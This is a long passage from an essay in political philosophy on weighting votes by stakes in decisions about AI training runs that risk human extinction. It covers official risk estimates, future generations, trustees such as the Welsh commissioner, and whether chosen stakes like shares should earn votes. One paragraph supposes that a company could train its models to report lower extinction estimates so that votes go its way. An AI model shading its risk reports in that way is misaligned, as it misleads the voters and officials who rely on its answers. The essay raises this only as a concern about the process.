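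The official figure strongly affects voting weights once the same ballot also covers jobs and profits. In the single vote on everything, where the investor gained 5 years from the run, an official estimate of 12.5 percent would leave her with no vote. Even the choice between two averages of the same survey would change the weights. If officials used the 2023 median of 5 percent, the investor would have a weight of 3 and the farmer 2. If they used the mean of 16.2 percent, the investor would have about 1.5 and the farmer about 6.5.

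Whoever chooses the people to survey has much the same power. At a public event at Harvard, the audience gave an average of 50.5 percent on an adapted version of the question that Grace put to researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap between the audience and the researchers to the audience having chosen to attend.

An official might ask AI systems for the probability instead of making these choices. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models' agreement is weak evidence because they learn from much of the same writing, so their answers aren't independent. Developers also have a financial interest in the figure. If it started to affect votes on training runs, a company could train its next model to give a lower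 one.

A panel of specialists is a more promising source. Brighouse and Fleurbaey generally reject extra votes for experts, but they allow a possible exception for a group whose members all have the same interests and differ only in knowledge. Voting theory shows that if people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability c, the group is most likely to be right when each person's weight is proportional to ln(c / (1 − c)). Someone who is right nine times out of ten should then have about five times the weight of someone who is right six times out of ten.

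Everyone wants to know the true chance of extinction, so the exception might cover a panel that only estimates the risk. It wouldn't cover the vote on whether to accept the risk, where the investor's interests differ from the farmer's. The difficulty is c, because nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and the people with the best records on other questions gave much lower estimates in 2022 than the people who knew most about AI.

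### Counting the possible loss and ignoring its probability

Some people would rather not estimate the risk. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it. The possible-loss rule suits people who would rather not estimate the risk because it gives everyone who could die a weight for all the years they could lose, and people's beliefs affect only how they vote.

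The rule goes badly wrong when the risk is tiny. Suppose a run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and would lead to a drug that gives a cancer patient 5 more years. The patient has a weight of 45. Two farmers who would gain nothing have a weight of 40 each, so together they can block the run by 80 to 45, although their combined expected loss is about 42 minutes of life.

A person can't gain votes by claiming that the risk is 90 percent instead of 10, but she can gain 40 by persuading officials that extinction is possible at all. The power therefore goes to whoever decides what counts as possible. Brown quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who says that scientific claims must be falsifiable and compares unfalsifiable ones to religious arguments. An official who agreed with her might rule that extinction from AI isn't an established possibility,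 and everyone would lose those 40 votes. If officials instead counted every imaginable danger, the whole world would get a vote on nearly everything, as it did under Goodin's "possibly affected" reading. A minimum probability, such as one in 100,000, would prevent both extremes, but somebody would again have to estimate the risk.

### A range of estimates and a higher majority

The range rule accounts for officials' uncertainty about the risk and makes it harder to approve a dangerous option. The training run that the investor, the worker and the farmer decided in a single vote passed at a 1 percent risk and failed at 5 percent, so it would fail if the credible range included both figures. Requiring a two-thirds majority also makes each vote against a run count as much as two votes for it. Many constitutions require a similar majority for amendments, even though amendments, unlike extinction,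 can be reversed.

This resembles double counting, since worried people again get extra influence. But every opponent gets the same extra influence, whether she puts the risk at 20 percent or 99 percent, so she has no reason to exaggerate the risk on her ballot. A single exaggerated answer of 100 percent could still raise the top of the range when officials collect estimates to set it. Officials could prevent this by leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers.

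Setting a range gives officials less power than setting one figure, at least when the range is wide. The investor's run already fails at 5 percent, so it doesn't matter whether officials put the top at 16 percent or 25. Choosing two-thirds over three-quarters matters more, and a legislature could make that choice once, before anyone knows which runs it will affect.

It is much harder to decide which option is riskier. Bostrom would say that delay is dangerous too, because 170,000 people die every day, and a government might say that if its own companies paused, a more reckless rival would get ahead. If officials accepted either argument, a ban would need the two-thirds majority and would fail even if 60 percent of voters favored it. Companies can now train unless somebody stops them, so a rule that made both options hard to approve would in practice let them continue. The range rule works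 only if a company needs approval before it trains. For a vote on extinction risk, defenders of the rule could say that "riskier" means more likely to cause extinction, which would answer Bostrom but not the government that fears a rival.

The common-estimate rule seems best for a separate vote on the danger, because it gives voters equal weights, which can be set without an official figure for the probability. People who want more protection against a mistake could also require the higher majority. When a single ballot covers the danger and everything else, there is no good way to avoid an official figure, but using a range at least lets voters see how much depends on it.

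### Whether the numbers do more harm than good

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, objects to this whole approach. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that putting numbers on speculative disasters gives a false impression of precision. Expected-value calculations work best with frequencies, such as how often a coin lands heads. A survey about extinction collects personal judgments of something that has never happened, and multiplying them by a number of years doesn't turn them into measurements. The paper cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say existential risk from AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to work out a rate.

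They also object that the numbers draw attention away from harms AI already causes. If a 1 percent chance of extinction is multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, no present harm can outweigh the result. They think this suits the companies, which can present themselves as responsible by funding research on a distant danger while avoiding accountability for exploited workers and discriminatory algorithms. Human extinction also looks like a neutral concern because nobody favors it, which makes it easier to avoid arguments about who gains and who loses from AI.

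The point about precision is largely right. The published estimates differ by a factor of thousands, so a voting weight such as 1.48 years depends much more on which survey an official chooses than on anything known about AI. But officials who refuse to use a number still have to give the farmer some number of votes. If they leave the danger out, they treat the risk as zero, and if they count all her 40 years, they treat extinction as certain. Describing the risk in words isn't safer, as the answers to YouGov suggest. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to put "speculative" risks in a separate, lower-priority category. A risk can be speculative because it is unlikely, or because nobody has found a good way to estimate it, and only the first is a reason to worry less.

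The complaint about attention depends on counting future people, who raise separate questions. For people alive today, a 1 percent risk of extinction takes 0.4 expected years from someone with 40 years left, which is less than the year or two that the worker loses with her job. Measured this way, the stakes in extinction don't automatically outweigh present harms, though at a 20 percent risk they would. Researchers who take the danger seriously also seem to keep other harms in mind. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9 percent named malicious use by people, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2 percent named structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption. Fewer named alignment problems. That is one small survey, and Loi and colleagues are more concerned about where money and political influence go. They report that the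 foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research.

AlgorithmWatch wants democratic decisions about which AI systems people should have, and it accepts that long-term risks matter. A separate vote on the risk of catastrophe, with everyone's vote counting equally, would fit both positions reasonably well, because a high estimate of that risk wouldn't reduce workers' votes in a decision about layoffs.

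## The stakes of future generations

Loi and colleagues worried that an almost unlimited number of future people would outweigh every present harm, and simple arithmetic supports this worry. If 125 million people are born each year and humanity lasts another 800,000 years, which would be about typical for a mammal species, 100 trillion people have yet to be born. If each of them counts as much as each of the 8.2 billion people alive now, future people together have about 12,000 times the weight of the living, and whoever votes for them can outvote everyone alive.

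If future people's stakes counted, even a tiny risk could decide the vote. If 100 trillion future people would each live 80 good years, a one-in-a-million added risk of extinction would take 8 billion expected years from them, nearly as much as living people would gain from one extra good year each. Everyone alive, including the investor, the worker and the farmer, could want a training run and still lose the vote.

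### Whether a person who is never born has a stake

A person's stake depends on how they would fare under each of two options, so it is hard to define for someone who exists under only one. Suppose Ada will be born in 2150 and live 80 good years if humanity survives. If humanity dies out in 2040, she will never exist, and it's unclear what number to compare with the 80. Counting that outcome as zero gives her a stake of 80 years, twice the farmer's, while assigning it no value gives her no stake. The two are easy to confuse, but zero describes a life that contains nothing good or bad, and Ada would have no life.

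Some philosophers count only people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides. On this view, extinction is terrible for the 8.2 billion people it kills and for nobody else. This fits the common belief that a couple who decide against a third child do not wrong that child. Others, such as Nils Holtug, hold that existence can benefit a person, so Ada's stake is as real as the farmer's. The couple's third child then has a stake too, and parents owe a justification to every child they could have had but didn't.

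Total utilitarians hold that a world with more good lives is better, whether or not it is better for anyone in particular. They can leave Ada's space blank and still consider extinction an enormous loss. Their view gives the living a strong reason to prevent extinction, but by itself it doesn't give Ada a vote, because the proportionality principle assigns votes according to each person's own stakes.

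Many people believe that we are permitted but not required to create people with good lives. Thornley (2024), in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, argues that every version of this belief has unacceptable implications in some cases, and that governments should therefore probably do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century. Even if he is right about what living people should do, that leaves open who should have votes.

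### Different choices, different people

Future people present a puzzle even if humanity survives. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so a policy that changes whom people marry or when they conceive also changes who is born. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that three centuries after a community chose between two major policies, no one living in it would have been born under the other policy. Suppose an AI training run kills no one but leaves the people of 2300 with 50 good years each. If the run had been canceled, different people would have lived in 2300, with 80 good years each. The people with 50 years can't complain that the run made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

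Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, uses the non-identity problem to defend the all-affected principle against the objection that it demands the impossible, since our decisions affect future people who can't take part in them. He replies that major political decisions hardly affect people in the distant future, because almost all of them would be different people if the decision had gone the other way. Those who will exist owe their existence to the decision, and those who won't exist are not there to be affected.

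He considers the objection that future people, whoever they are, will have a common interest in our not leaving nuclear waste around. He replies that none of them whose life is worth living has that interest, because if we had disposed of the waste more safely, different people would have been born instead. He still thinks careless disposal is wrong, but not because it wrongs anyone.

Not everyone finds this convincing. González-Ricoy (2025), in *Democracy and Future Generations*, mentions one way around the problem, which is to give rights to future people as a type rather than as particular individuals. Just as whoever is mayor in 2040 will have an interest in the town's finances, whoever is alive in 2300 will have an interest in clean water. This approach works well for nuclear waste but badly for extinction, which would leave nobody alive in 2300 to have the interest.

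Another answer relies on the overlap between generations. *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?* (2025), a reply to the philosopher Axel Gosseries, argues that this approach can justify more than he allows. A girl born this year may live past 2100, and she already exists, so the non-identity problem doesn't apply to her. Keeping the world livable into her old age also keeps it livable for people born in 2090. About two billion people are under 15 now. Most of them can't vote, and they all have a stake in extinction on every view discussed here.

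### Guardians for possible people

Gustaf Arrhenius, in a chapter of Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), asks what would happen if future people did have representatives. He argues that defining a perfectly democratic decision as one in which everyone's influence matches how much the decision affects them implies only that no decision so far has been perfectly democratic. To conclude that anyone ought to represent future people, one must also assume that decisions should be as democratic as possible and that such representatives make them more democratic.

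In an example from Tännsjö, policy A leads to ten billion very happy people and policy B to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If guardians spoke only for the people who will actually exist, they would approve of either policy, since the people they represented would be glad to be alive. If every possible person had a guardian with one vote, B would win by eleven billion votes to ten billion. Weighting the votes by stakes corrects this. If a very happy life is worth 80 and a barely good one is worth 1, A wins by 800 billion to 11 billion.

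But the same weights would favor B if it led to a trillion people, by 1,000 billion to 800 billion. Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion. The result follows from the theorem on weighted majorities. If nonexistence counts as zero and f leaves the numbers unchanged, each guardian's weight is the value of one life, so the side with the larger total well-being wins. Both Tännsjö and Arrhenius find that giving possible people influence in proportion to their stakes leads to total utilitarianism. Anyone who dislikes total utilitarianism therefore has a reason to refuse possible people weighted votes.

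Tännsjö is a total utilitarian, yet he thinks these guardians are far too fanciful to be worth having. He wants living people to vote on what is morally right instead of on their own interests, and he relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 1,001 people judges a question independently and is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if each is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is almost always wrong. People who stand to gain from a training run may well misjudge what they owe to the people of 2300, and may all err in the same direction.

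### Nobody left to complain

Tännsjö observes that nobody would be left to complain if humanity died out, and that nobody would complain in a future full of moderately happy people either. One might infer from the lack of protest that extinction would be bad only for the people it killed, or not bad at all if it were painless.

The people it kills can complain beforehand, as the farmer can now. The inference also has a consequence that few would accept. Tännsjö imagines another future whose people are so miserable that they would ask why anyone brought them into existence. Any long future will include some miserable lives, so if the aim were to leave no one with a complaint, everyone should agree to stop having children. A few philosophers accept this, but most people would take it as a reason to reject the premise. Tännsjö's own remarks on nuclear waste also count against the premise, since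 he thinks an act can be wrong when nobody has a complaint.

*Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People* offers a different argument, based on democracy itself. Citizens take turns governing and being governed, and anyone who accepts this consents in principle to others governing after her, including people not yet born. That seems a good reason not to bind later generations, but it is less clear that agreeing to hand over power requires ensuring that someone exists to receive it.

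### Discounts, caps and exclusion

Future people can count without outweighing the living if their weight shrinks with distance in time or if a rule limits their share of the votes. The table keeps the figure of 125 million births a year.

| Treatment of future people | Their total weight, in living people | Share left to the living |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 100 trillion | 0.008% |
| Discount of 0.1% a year | 125 billion | 6% |
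| Discount of 1% a year | 12.5 billion | 40% |
| Discount of 3% a year | 4.2 billion | 66% |
| Cap of one-third of all votes | 4.1 billion | 67% |
| No weight | 0 | 100% |

Future generations' share of the stakes depends almost entirely on the discount rate, and any rate above zero is hard to defend. At 1 percent a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Economists often discount because they expect future people to be richer. Thompson (2010) replies in *Representing Future Generations* that knowledge and wealth may not compensate for irreversible damage, and extinction is the extreme case.

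A better reason to give future people less weight is that they may never exist. If other dangers carry a 0.01 percent chance of ending humanity each year, the expected number of future births falls from 100 trillion to 1.25 trillion. The living then have about 0.7 percent of the weight, roughly 80 times as much as before but still a small share.

A cap openly gives up proportionality. If a trustee held a third of the votes and voted against a training run, the run would need the support of three-quarters of the living. The cap would then work much like the higher majority that the range rule requires. If the trustee voted for the run, a quarter of the living could impose it on the rest. A cap is therefore safer if the trustee may only vote against adding risk.

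The strict view that only people who will exist anyway have stakes implies leaving future people out altogether. People who care about the future may also leave them out for a modest procedural reason, because they think nobody could use future people's votes properly.

### Survival and the quality of the future

The calculations so far treat the future as either existing or not. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, attacks a rule of thumb of Bostrom's that people who want to do impartial good should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. That category includes permanent ruin as well as extinction. The article divides the effect of an action into two parts:

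change in value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, x is the action, and b is doing nothing useful. The first part measures the change in humanity's chances, and the second measures the change in the value of survival.

Its main example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would make every later year 5 percent worse through authoritarian control. If a future with neither harm is worth 1, the lower risk adds 0.01 and the authoritarian control subtracts 0.05, so the world government does more harm than good. Bostrom's rule recommends it anyway. Something similar could happen with an AI treaty. Suppose the treaty cut the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 3 percent but put all advanced AI permanently under two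 governments, and this made the future 4 percent worse. The expected value of the future would be 0.95 without the treaty and about 0.93 with it.

Bostrom's rule would be right if almost every surviving civilization ended up close to the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might work out what is morally best and not care. The rule would also be right if every other effect faded with time, as empires and laws have so far. But the article argues that advanced AI could make arrangements permanent, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups and enforce a constitution indefinitely. It rates such a lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. That estimate is a guess about machines that don't exist yet, but it is enough to show that a trustee for future people would need to ask who controls AI as well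 as whether it kills everyone.

The article also points out that replacing humans with AI systems would not end civilization descended from humans. A trustee who counted those systems among future people might therefore vote quite differently from one who counted only humans.

### What risks future people would accept

A trustee has to decide how much risk to take on behalf of people she can't ask. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose as a cautious person would. Richard Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024) considers what such caution implies about human extinction.

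Suppose the future has a 70 percent chance of being wonderful, worth 100, and a 30 percent chance of being dreadful, worth −100. Its average worth is 40. Under Buchak's theory, a cautious person may give the better outcome less weight than its probability, for example 0.7² = 0.49. The dreadful outcome then gets the other 0.51, which makes the future worth −2. Extinction is worth 0, so the cautious trustee should prefer extinction.

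These figures come from *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024), which rejects the argument at every step. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. In an example of Pettigrew's, a lead hiker must decide whether to climb on in bad weather for the sake of a view. He is roped to others and can't consult them. Most people think he should turn back. Pettigrew explains this by saying that some of the others are cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find it more natural to say that he shouldn't expose them to serious harm without their consent. Their explanation seems better, and it applies at least as well to a company about to train a dangerous model.

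Their second objection is that our choices affect which attitudes to risk future people will have. A parent can have a child now or a different child later. The first would have either a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude would favor having waited, and the risk-loving child's would favor having gambled, so if the parent's choice is judged by the attitude of the child she has, she will have chosen wrongly either way.

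One could judge each option by the attitudes of the people it would produce. In another of their examples, a couple choose between a suburb where children grow up cautious and a city where they grow up bold. The child's chances in life are slightly worse in the city, but a bold child would rate them higher, so by this standard the couple should move there. An AI company could use the same reasoning to defend a dangerous future, arguing that people raised in it would enjoy danger.

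Finally, they argue that even a very cautious trustee shouldn't try to cause extinction. She could work against tyranny and war directly, which would reduce the risk of a dreadful future and help people alive now. Faster progress toward dangerous AI might lead to the outcome she fears, by leaving humanity alive but powerless.

### Trustees and the whole electorate

Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive the proportionality principle from the more basic principle that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. People who can represent themselves should do so. When people can't, their share of power should go to whoever is most likely to take proper account of their interests.

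They don't want parents to cast extra votes for their children on the main political questions, because parents have no special insight into a child's long-term political interests. They would spread the children's share equally over the electorate. They think the case for doing this is even stronger for future generations. Most adults have or may have descendants, and designing institutions on the assumption that the rest don't care about the future would be insulting and might make them care less. Arrhenius objects that they never explain why the electorate as a whole would be a suitable trustee.

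Suppose 100 trillion future people would each lose 80 years of life, and 8.2 billion voters share equally in representing them. Each voter then represents about 976,000 lost years, which at a 1 percent risk of extinction gives roughly 9,800 years of voting weight. The difference between the investor's own net stake of 4.6 years and the farmer's 0.4 is negligible by comparison, so everybody gets practically the same vote. Anyone who accepts that future people have stakes therefore has an argument for equal votes on extinction that works at much lower risks than the argument from the voters' own lives.

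But the future people's votes follow the living voters' choices. If 60 percent of living voters support a run because it will make them richer, 60 percent of the future people's votes go to it too. Thompson gives several reasons to expect this. People prefer what is near to what is distant, representatives answer to those who live under the laws now, terms of office are short, and there are many older voters.

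Lawrence and Reder (2025) use the all-affected principle to argue for separate proxies for future generations in international bodies. But future people can't dismiss a trustee who represents them. *The Politics of Non‐Existence* distinguishes two failures that follow. Misrepresentation occurs when someone gives a biased or ill-informed account of what future people need, and negligence occurs when nobody considers them properly. An AI company that justified rapid training by the diseases it would cure in 2200 could be guilty of misrepresentation, and a parliament that never discussed 2200 could be guilty of negligence.

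### The Welsh commissioner

Wales has had a trustee of this kind since 2016. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do, and created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint for seven years. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how they make decisions and publish recommendations. A body that receives recommendations must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to, and it must publish its response. The commissioner has no vote in the Welsh parliament and can't veto decisions or impose fines.

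The best-known case concerns a motorway that the Welsh government planned around Newport, across protected wetlands. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued publicly against it. The public inquiry's inspector recommended building it, but in June 2019 First Minister Mark Drakeford refused, citing the cost and environmental damage. Nobody can say how much Howe's opposition mattered, since the cost alone might have stopped the road. The same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act against a school closure, ruling that its language was too general to enforce in that way.

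This record suggests that a commissioner can make officials explain themselves and strengthen a politician who already has doubts, but it gives no evidence that one could stop something a government badly wanted. Living voters can also abolish such an office. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations with some power to delay bills, and let the post lapse after its first holder's term ended in 2006. A Welsh-style commissioner for AI would need the right to inspect companies, which the Welsh one lacks, and a worldwide one would need governments to agree on an appointment.

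### How a trustee would vote on the pace of AI

A trustee who gave full weight to 100 trillion future people would be far more patient than the living. Delaying superintelligence by a year would deprive future people of at most about one year of benefits out of 800,000. On that assumption, she should vote for such a delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in 800,000.

Delay looks worse if superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would almost eliminate them. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date can then be applied to humanity as if it were a single person with that yearly chance of dying. If the launch risk is 20 percent today and safety improves at the same rate as in the earlier calculation, the trustee should wait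 about 29 years, compared with eight months for the average living person.

The trustee's vote on a permanent ban should depend on how safe humanity would be without superintelligence, which is no easier to estimate than the risk from AI. At a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, humanity without superintelligence could expect to last only about 1,000 more years. If a successful launch gave it 800,000, she should accept almost any one-time risk rather than never launch, like the patient in Bostrom's comparison. But if the dangers other than AI added up to one in a million a year, humanity could expect to last a million years without superintelligence, and she should vote for the ban.

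She would also have to consider that reckless rivals might gain from a pause. She would have to consider the quality of the future too, since survival could be worth less if a pause left a tyranny in permanent control. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, notes that measures against one kind of disaster may make another more likely.

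Thompson's trustee would need fewer numbers. Thompson admits that nobody knows what distant generations will want, and concludes that the living should protect those generations' ability to decide for themselves by keeping the democratic process working and under citizens' competent control. His trustee would vote against a serious risk of extinction, because extinction would leave no citizens, and against giving AI powers that people couldn't take back. She might not worry much about a legal ban on superintelligence, even one described as permanent, because a later legislature could repeal it.

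## Stakes that people chose or created themselves

Self-created stakes are those that result from a person's own choices, and people disagree about whether such stakes should earn votes. An investor, for example, stands to gain from AI only because she bought shares, whereas people born in 2150 will have had no part in creating the dangers they inherit.

### Shares, jobs, national industries and habits

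Shares and venture investments are the clearest example of a chosen stake. The investor could have put her savings into government bonds instead, and then a ban on AI training would have cost her nothing.

Jobs and stock options at AI companies come close behind. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million among roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, about six times the inflation-adjusted average at Google around the time it went public. A pause can't take away some of that money, because employees have already sold shares for cash. According to HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*, OpenAI has held at least eight share sales in five years, which paid its employees more than $9 billion.

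Some countries have also built their economies around AI. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, and many people there would lose their jobs in a long pause in AI training. Taiwanese governments and companies chose to specialize in chips decades ago, so a 25-year-old engineer there chose her employer but had no say in her country's dependence on the industry.

Users create stakes by coming to rely on an AI system. A blind woman may use one every day to read letters and describe photographs. Her stake depends on which options people are comparing. If companies stop training new models but keep the old ones running, she loses only future improvements. If they switch off the old ones too, she may lose much of her independence.

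Choice and foresight are both matters of degree in all these cases. A translator who trained in 2005 chose her profession but could hardly have known that a machine would do the work. A researcher who joined an AI company in 2026 knew that governments might stop her work.

### Four views of chosen stakes

On one view, every real stake counts, wherever it came from. Angell and Huseby base voting rights on autonomy, and people exercise autonomy largely by choosing work and projects. If a scientist has spent ten years on a system that might cure a disease, a decision to stop it deeply affects her life plans, and it would be odd to ignore this just because she chose those plans.

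Angell and Huseby recognize that their view could give rich people more votes, because wealth creates interests. They reply that decisions about property also affect people who own none. If a rich person wants to build a factory, others may want to protect wildlife, keep land for recreation or house the poor, and their combined interests can outweigh hers. They concede that some rich people will still have more total influence than some poor people, but say the same could be true of anyone with many or strong interests.

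The reply works for frontier AI only if the danger is fairly large. At an added risk of one in a million, 10 million investors who each gained 5 years would outvote 8 billion farmers by about 150 to 1. A defender can say that the investors should win if the estimate is right, but then the result depends entirely on the estimate. Excluding offensive interests wouldn't change the result, because the investors want the profits in spite of the danger and don't want anyone to come to harm.

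Goodin and Tanasoca, who reject extra votes for people with more interests, compare their additional interests to expensive tastes. In the debate about equality of wealth, where this comparison comes from, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man who deliberately develops a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret, and then needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied. Few people would think that others owe him the extra money. Similarly, the farmer could say that she shouldn't have to give up influence over her own survival because someone else placed a large bet on AI.

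This is convincing about the investor but not about everyone with a large stake. A person with a rare cancer may have far more to gain from medical AI than her neighbors, and she didn't choose to have it. Goodin and Tanasoca's rule treats her and the investor alike, since everyone gets the same total number of votes whether or not they chose their interests. Someone who objects only to chosen stakes would need a different rule.

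Christiano's distinction between ex ante and actual stakes suggests one way to treat such stakes. Ex ante stakes don't depend on how resources are distributed, so if votes were based on them, the investor's shares would give her no extra votes. She would have the same stake as the farmer, 0.4 years at a 1 percent risk, however many shares she bought. The worker's case is harder because her loss depends on her savings, which are a resource, and arguably on her training, which is also a resource.

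In *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, Christiano also argues that if people start with equal capacities and then knowingly make agreements that narrow their later options, the resulting inequality isn't unfair. On that reasoning, an investor who ties up her savings in AI, knowing that governments may restrict it, can't complain if she has little power over the restrictions. The translator had no such warning, so she could complain. Christiano was writing about whole systems of agreements rather than a single training run, but foresight seems a better test here than choice alone.

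The remaining view is that those who invest and build have earned control. Nozick, who raised the case of the rejected suitor, held that people may do as they like with what they have acquired fairly, as long as they don't violate anyone's rights. The founders and investors of an AI company risked their own money and years of work, and without them there would be no system to vote on. If outsiders could take over the decision once a system was built, fewer people would invest in one or build one.

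This is a good argument for letting owners decide what to charge for a model or which products to build with it. It doesn't justify letting them endanger other people, because the investor's right to risk her own money didn't include a right to risk the farmer's life. A woman who builds a house has earned the right to decide who enters it, but not to burn waste that poisons her neighbors. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly argue that rights protect people's choices about their own lives but allow limits on activities that harm others, such as pollution.

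### Buying influence

If every stake earns votes, people can get more votes by acquiring bigger stakes. In the single vote on everything, the investor would gain 5 years from the training run, the worker would lose 1, and the farmer would be affected only by the danger. If the investor bought enough extra shares to double her gain to 10 years, she would get more votes.

| | Investor gains 5 years | Investor gains 10 years |
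|---|---|---|
| Investor's share of gross stakes at 1% risk | 75% | 85% |
| Worker's share | 19% | 11% |
| Farmer's share | 6% | 3% |
| Highest risk at which the run passes, gross weights | 10% | 22.5% |
| Highest risk at which it passes, net weights | 3.3% | 7.5% |

The purchase doesn't change the result at a 1 percent risk, because she already had three-quarters of the votes, but it does at higher risks. With either kind of weight, her extra shares let her expose the other two to more than twice as much danger as before, though nothing in their lives has changed.

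The size of the investor's gain depends on when people vote. This complicates one possible defense of the welfare argument, that the run is worth more because she really does gain 10 years. If she could have put the same money into other companies before buying the shares and gained 8 years, AI would have made a difference of only 2 years to her. Once she has bought the shares and can't get the money back, she loses all 10 if the run is canceled. Her stake is five times larger when the vote is held after she invests, so a company that wanted votes would raise money before asking for permission.

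If welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, doubling a stake takes more than doubling the money. If a payoff that quadrupled the investor's wealth was worth 5 years to her, a payoff worth 10 years would have to multiply her wealth by 16. This makes it expensive for one rich person to buy control. A company could gain control more cheaply by giving shares to people who have little. On the same assumption, $10,000 in shares adds almost 700 times as much welfare for someone who has $10,000 as for someone who has $10 million. If the shares were genuine, this would be a kind of profit sharing that left the recipients better off. It would also create a large bloc of voters in favor of imposing a risk on people who received no shares.

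Freiman (2014) argues in *Vote Markets* that states should let people sell their votes under certain conditions, partly because a sale benefits both the buyer and the seller. If the investor bought the farmer's vote, the farmer would at least get paid for it. But when the investor buys shares instead, she halves the farmer's influence and pays whoever sold her the shares.

Some governments already offer something similar by fast-tracking the citizenship applications of foreigners who make large investments. This is one of the practices that Tanasoca examines in her book, according to GLOBALCIT's *The Ethics of Multiple Citizenship*. An investor who becomes a citizen this way still gets only one vote, however much she pays, whereas under gross or net weights each further purchase would give her more influence.

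Goodin and Tanasoca's rule makes it harder, but not impossible, for people to gain influence by increasing their own stakes. Suppose each of the three people also has 10 years at stake in other decisions and divides one vote among all the decisions in proportion to her stakes. When the investor doubles her gain, her share of the votes on the run rises from 68 to 76 percent, but she loses influence over the other decisions and can never put more than one vote into the run.

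A simpler remedy is to count only the stakes people had before anyone proposed the run. Companies similarly set a date by which shareholders must own their shares to vote at a meeting. A cutoff date would work for a single run but less well for a long series, since investors could buy shares today to have votes on the next run. A separate vote on the danger, with one vote per person, would avoid the problem completely, because no purchase could raise anyone's weight.

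### Accepted and imposed risks

The investor may lose her money, a risk she accepted in return for a possible profit, and she may die along with everyone else. She has arguably accepted the risk of death too, because she helps to pay for the run. The farmer never agreed to that risk and gets nothing for bearing it.

Most people think it matters whether a person chose a risk or had it imposed on them. A mountaineer may take a 1 percent risk of death for the view, but she may not impose the same risk on a stranger. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that, for similar benefits, people tolerate roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from imposed ones. Psychologists later disputed this and attributed much of the gap to people's dread of large disasters, a dread that would also apply to extinction.

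If voting weights ignore the risk to people who have accepted it, the votes in the three-person example barely change. The investor's gross stake falls from 5.4 years to 5, and her share of the votes falls from 75 percent to 74. Her net stake rises from 4.6 years to 5, because the risk no longer offsets her gain. Her influence comes from her profits, so a rule meant to protect the farmer would have to discount them.

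Accepting the risk of extinction from AI also means less than accepting the risks of mountaineering. A climber can turn back, but an investor who changes her mind and sells her shares still faces the same risk. Employees who accept the danger can't accept it for their children.

A judge may not hear a case about a company she owns shares in, and the investor has a similar conflict of interest. But she would also die if the run went wrong, so taking away her vote because she helped create the danger would ignore the 40 years of life she would lose.

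It would also be hard to say who had created the danger. Investors and engineers did, but so, in a small way, did everyone who pays for an AI subscription or whose pension fund owns shares in a chip company. Without a threshold, a rule disqualifying people who helped create the danger could exclude hundreds of millions. The rule would discourage people who want to make AI safer from working at the companies that build it, where they may do the most good. Giving the builders one vote each on the danger, like everyone else, with no extra weight for their profits, seems fairer than punishing or rewarding them.

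### Compensation instead of votes

If a government stopped the run, it could pay the investor for her loss instead of giving her more votes beforehand. At a 5 percent risk, stopping the run would make her lose 3 years and the other two gain 5 years in total, so they could in principle compensate her and still be better off. At 1 percent, she would lose 4.6 years and they would gain 1.8, so they couldn't. A rule that allowed a ban only if the winners could compensate the losers would therefore give the same results as a vote with net weights.

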